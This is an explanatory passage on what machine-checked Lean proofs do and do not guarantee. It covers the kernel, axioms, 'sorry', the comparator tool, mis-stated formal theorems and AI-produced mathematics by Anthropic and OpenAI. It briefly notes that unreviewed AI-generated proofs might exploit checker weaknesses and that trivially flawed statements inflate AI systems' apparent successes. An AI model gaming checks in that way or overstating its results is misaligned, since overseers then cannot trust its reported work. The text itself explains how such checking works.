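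She can estimate s by adding claims she knows are false to the batch before the auditor gets it. If the auditor catches 32 out of 40, s is about 80%, and the limit from 59 clean checks of the report's own claims rises from 5% to about 6%. As with the earlier test of two checkers, the planted claims must resemble the report's own errors, and she can't plant a false claim that she believes. She or the auditor would have to read the pharmacy standard to find out that the slide was wrong.

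## What machine-checked proof guarantees

A mathematical claim can pass a very strict check even when nobody knew the answer in advance, because a trained reader can inspect each step of its proof. But people miss errors in long proofs, so mathematicians increasingly use proof assistants, programs that check every step mechanically. These programs provide the best evidence that following a procedure can make a claim reliable.

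### How a proof assistant works

Most of the recent results use Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. A user first writes a statement in Lean's formal language, where every symbol has an exact definition. For example, `∀ a b : ℕ, a + b = b + a` means that for all natural numbers a and b (0, 1, 2 and so on), a + b equals b + a.

The user, or a language model, then writes a proof. Lean translates it into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step in the translation follows from Lean's rules, its axioms, and earlier definitions and theorems. Many of those definitions and theorems come from Mathlib, a library that volunteers maintain.

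*Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean's developers kept the kernel small and separate so that people could trust a proof without trusting the rest of the system. They don't have to trust the proof's author either. A model that gets most of its steps wrong wastes time, but the kernel rejects its invalid proofs. No comparable check protects a research agent's citations, because their quality depends on how carefully the agent read its sources.

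### What acceptance depends on

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. This guarantees the claim a reader cares about only if the kernel works correctly, the axioms are sound, and the formal statement means what people take it to mean.

Lean has three standard axioms, but users can add their own, and the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or inconsistent ones undermine every proof that uses them. Users can also fill a missing step with "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom that can prove anything. According to the same reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, two blue ticks appear beside a theorem once the kernel accepts its proof, even if the proof relies on an earlier result that still contains a "sorry". The ticks alone could mislead a reader, but a one-line command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including any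 use of "sorry".

The same page recommends stricter checks for proofs whose authors might exploit a weakness in the system, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. In the strictest check, someone trustworthy writes the intended statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and runs it through one or more kernels.

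Checking a proof with several kernels is better than using one because Lean, like other software, has had bugs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) notes that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the first complete alternative to the official Lean 4 kernel, along with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct. Two such kernels probably share fewer errors than two language models trained on much the same text, although both kernels would be wrong if Lean's logic were unsound.

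The most demanding test so far came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

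1. The formal statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
4. Several kernels accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors. Nobody can read 17 million lines, but people can read the statement and the definitions it uses, so they could concentrate on whether these correctly express the hypothesis, which no kernel can check.

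A reader can be confident that such a theorem is true without understanding why. Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long and rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The proof had met none of these requirements, but the evidence that it was correct was already much stronger than for most published theorems.

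### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel can't tell whether a formal statement says what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians spent well over a century trying to prove, says that however far we count, there is a larger prime number p for which p + 2 is also prime. In Lean:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

Now suppose the author types an arrow, which means "if … then", in place of the first `∧`, which means "and":

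`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

This formula means that for every n there is a number p such that, if p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime. In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so choosing p equal to n proves the formula. For n = 10, the claim becomes "if 10 is larger than 10, then 10 and 12 are both prime", which counts as true. Every kernel would correctly accept this proof, and the list of axioms would look normal. Only someone who compared the formula with the English sentence would notice that it does not express the twin prime conjecture.

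Experts make mistakes in formal statements fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven, the models found that the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

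The paper also gives figures for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures written in Lean. By 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to faulty ones. One statement may need several corrections, so these figures don't show what share of the statements were faulty.

Faulty formal statements can be much more common among the problems an AI system appears to solve than among those it attempts. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems, and 20 of the formal statements have a flaw that makes them trivial. If the system can solve 3% of the other 980, it will prove about 29 of those and all 20 flawed ones, so about 40% of its apparent solutions will be worthless. If it can solve 60%, it will prove 588 sound statements, and the flawed ones will make up only about 3% of its successes. Better models therefore reduce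 this problem, whereas they made the selection of faulty benchmark questions worse. A two-line proof of a famous problem would also arouse suspicion, so flaws are harder to catch when they leave a statement that is still difficult to prove but less important.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* accuses OpenAI of overselling a result of roughly this kind. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of another million-dollar problem. After the Lean code came out, the critique objected that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless further results accompany it. This is one hostile critic's view, but rerunning the code couldn't settle the dispute, because it concerns what statement the prize requires.

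A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the code often places stronger conditions on functions than the paper does, so Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

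### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematics by an unreleased model. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related problems. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company formalised "many" of the proofs in Lean and will add more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share at about 42% of the main results. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that some unformalised results could contain problems and promised quick corrections. The model formalised every argument in an earlier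 set of ten results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

The first corrections came within a day. A sign error in one manuscript invalidated its argument and a construction used in two others, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on the wrong sign.

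Confirming the results is taking longer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

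AI review of the unformalised proofs would help, but it is a much weaker check than a kernel. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI reviewer, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a draft that had passed 12 rounds of checks by leading models. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often OSVerify itself misses errors.

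### Claims that have no kernel

Lean could give only limited help with a factual report. Someone could enter the opening and closing dates of the British investigation into Amazon's marketplace as axioms, and Lean's kernel could then confirm how many days the investigation lasted. But the kernel would also accept a false closing date, because Lean can't check the date against what happened in Britain. Most claims in a research report, like those dates, describe events, measurements or people's statements, and logic alone can't show that they are true.

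Some claims come much closer to mathematics, because a program can check all or part of what they say.

| Claim | What a program can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is 83 × 97 | The whole claim | Nothing |
| Revenue rose 12%, from $250 million to $280 million | 280 is 12% more than 250 | Whether the revenue figures are right |
| The judgment contains this sentence | The sentence occurs in the file | Whether the file is the genuine judgment |
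| This program sorts any list | It sorted the lists that someone tried | Whether it sorts every other list |

A formal proof could cover every list in the last row, but the user would then have to trust that the program on the computer behaves like the one in the proof.

Here too, the formal statement can differ from the intended one. A reader who sees "revenue rose 12%" may assume the figure is adjusted for inflation, when the program only divided one number by another. An exact quotation can also mislead, as in the earlier example of a lawyer's filing.

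Mechanical checks on ordinary prose can also reject true claims, because people write the same thing in many ways. A simple program would find no match between "$1.2 billion" and "1,200 million dollars", or between two copies of a sentence with different quotation marks. The number-comparing rule in the automated fact-checker described earlier rejected far more supported claims than unsupported ones. Lean avoids this problem because authors must write in its language. A company could similarly require its research agent to submit every calculation as code and every quotation with its exact location in the source.

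Suppose the agent does this for a report of 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. If 60 of the false claims are miscalculations or misquotations, a program could find them all and the agent could correct them, so the share of false claims would fall from 20% to 14%. The other 140 false claims would remain, so the company should label only the calculations and quotations "machine-checked".
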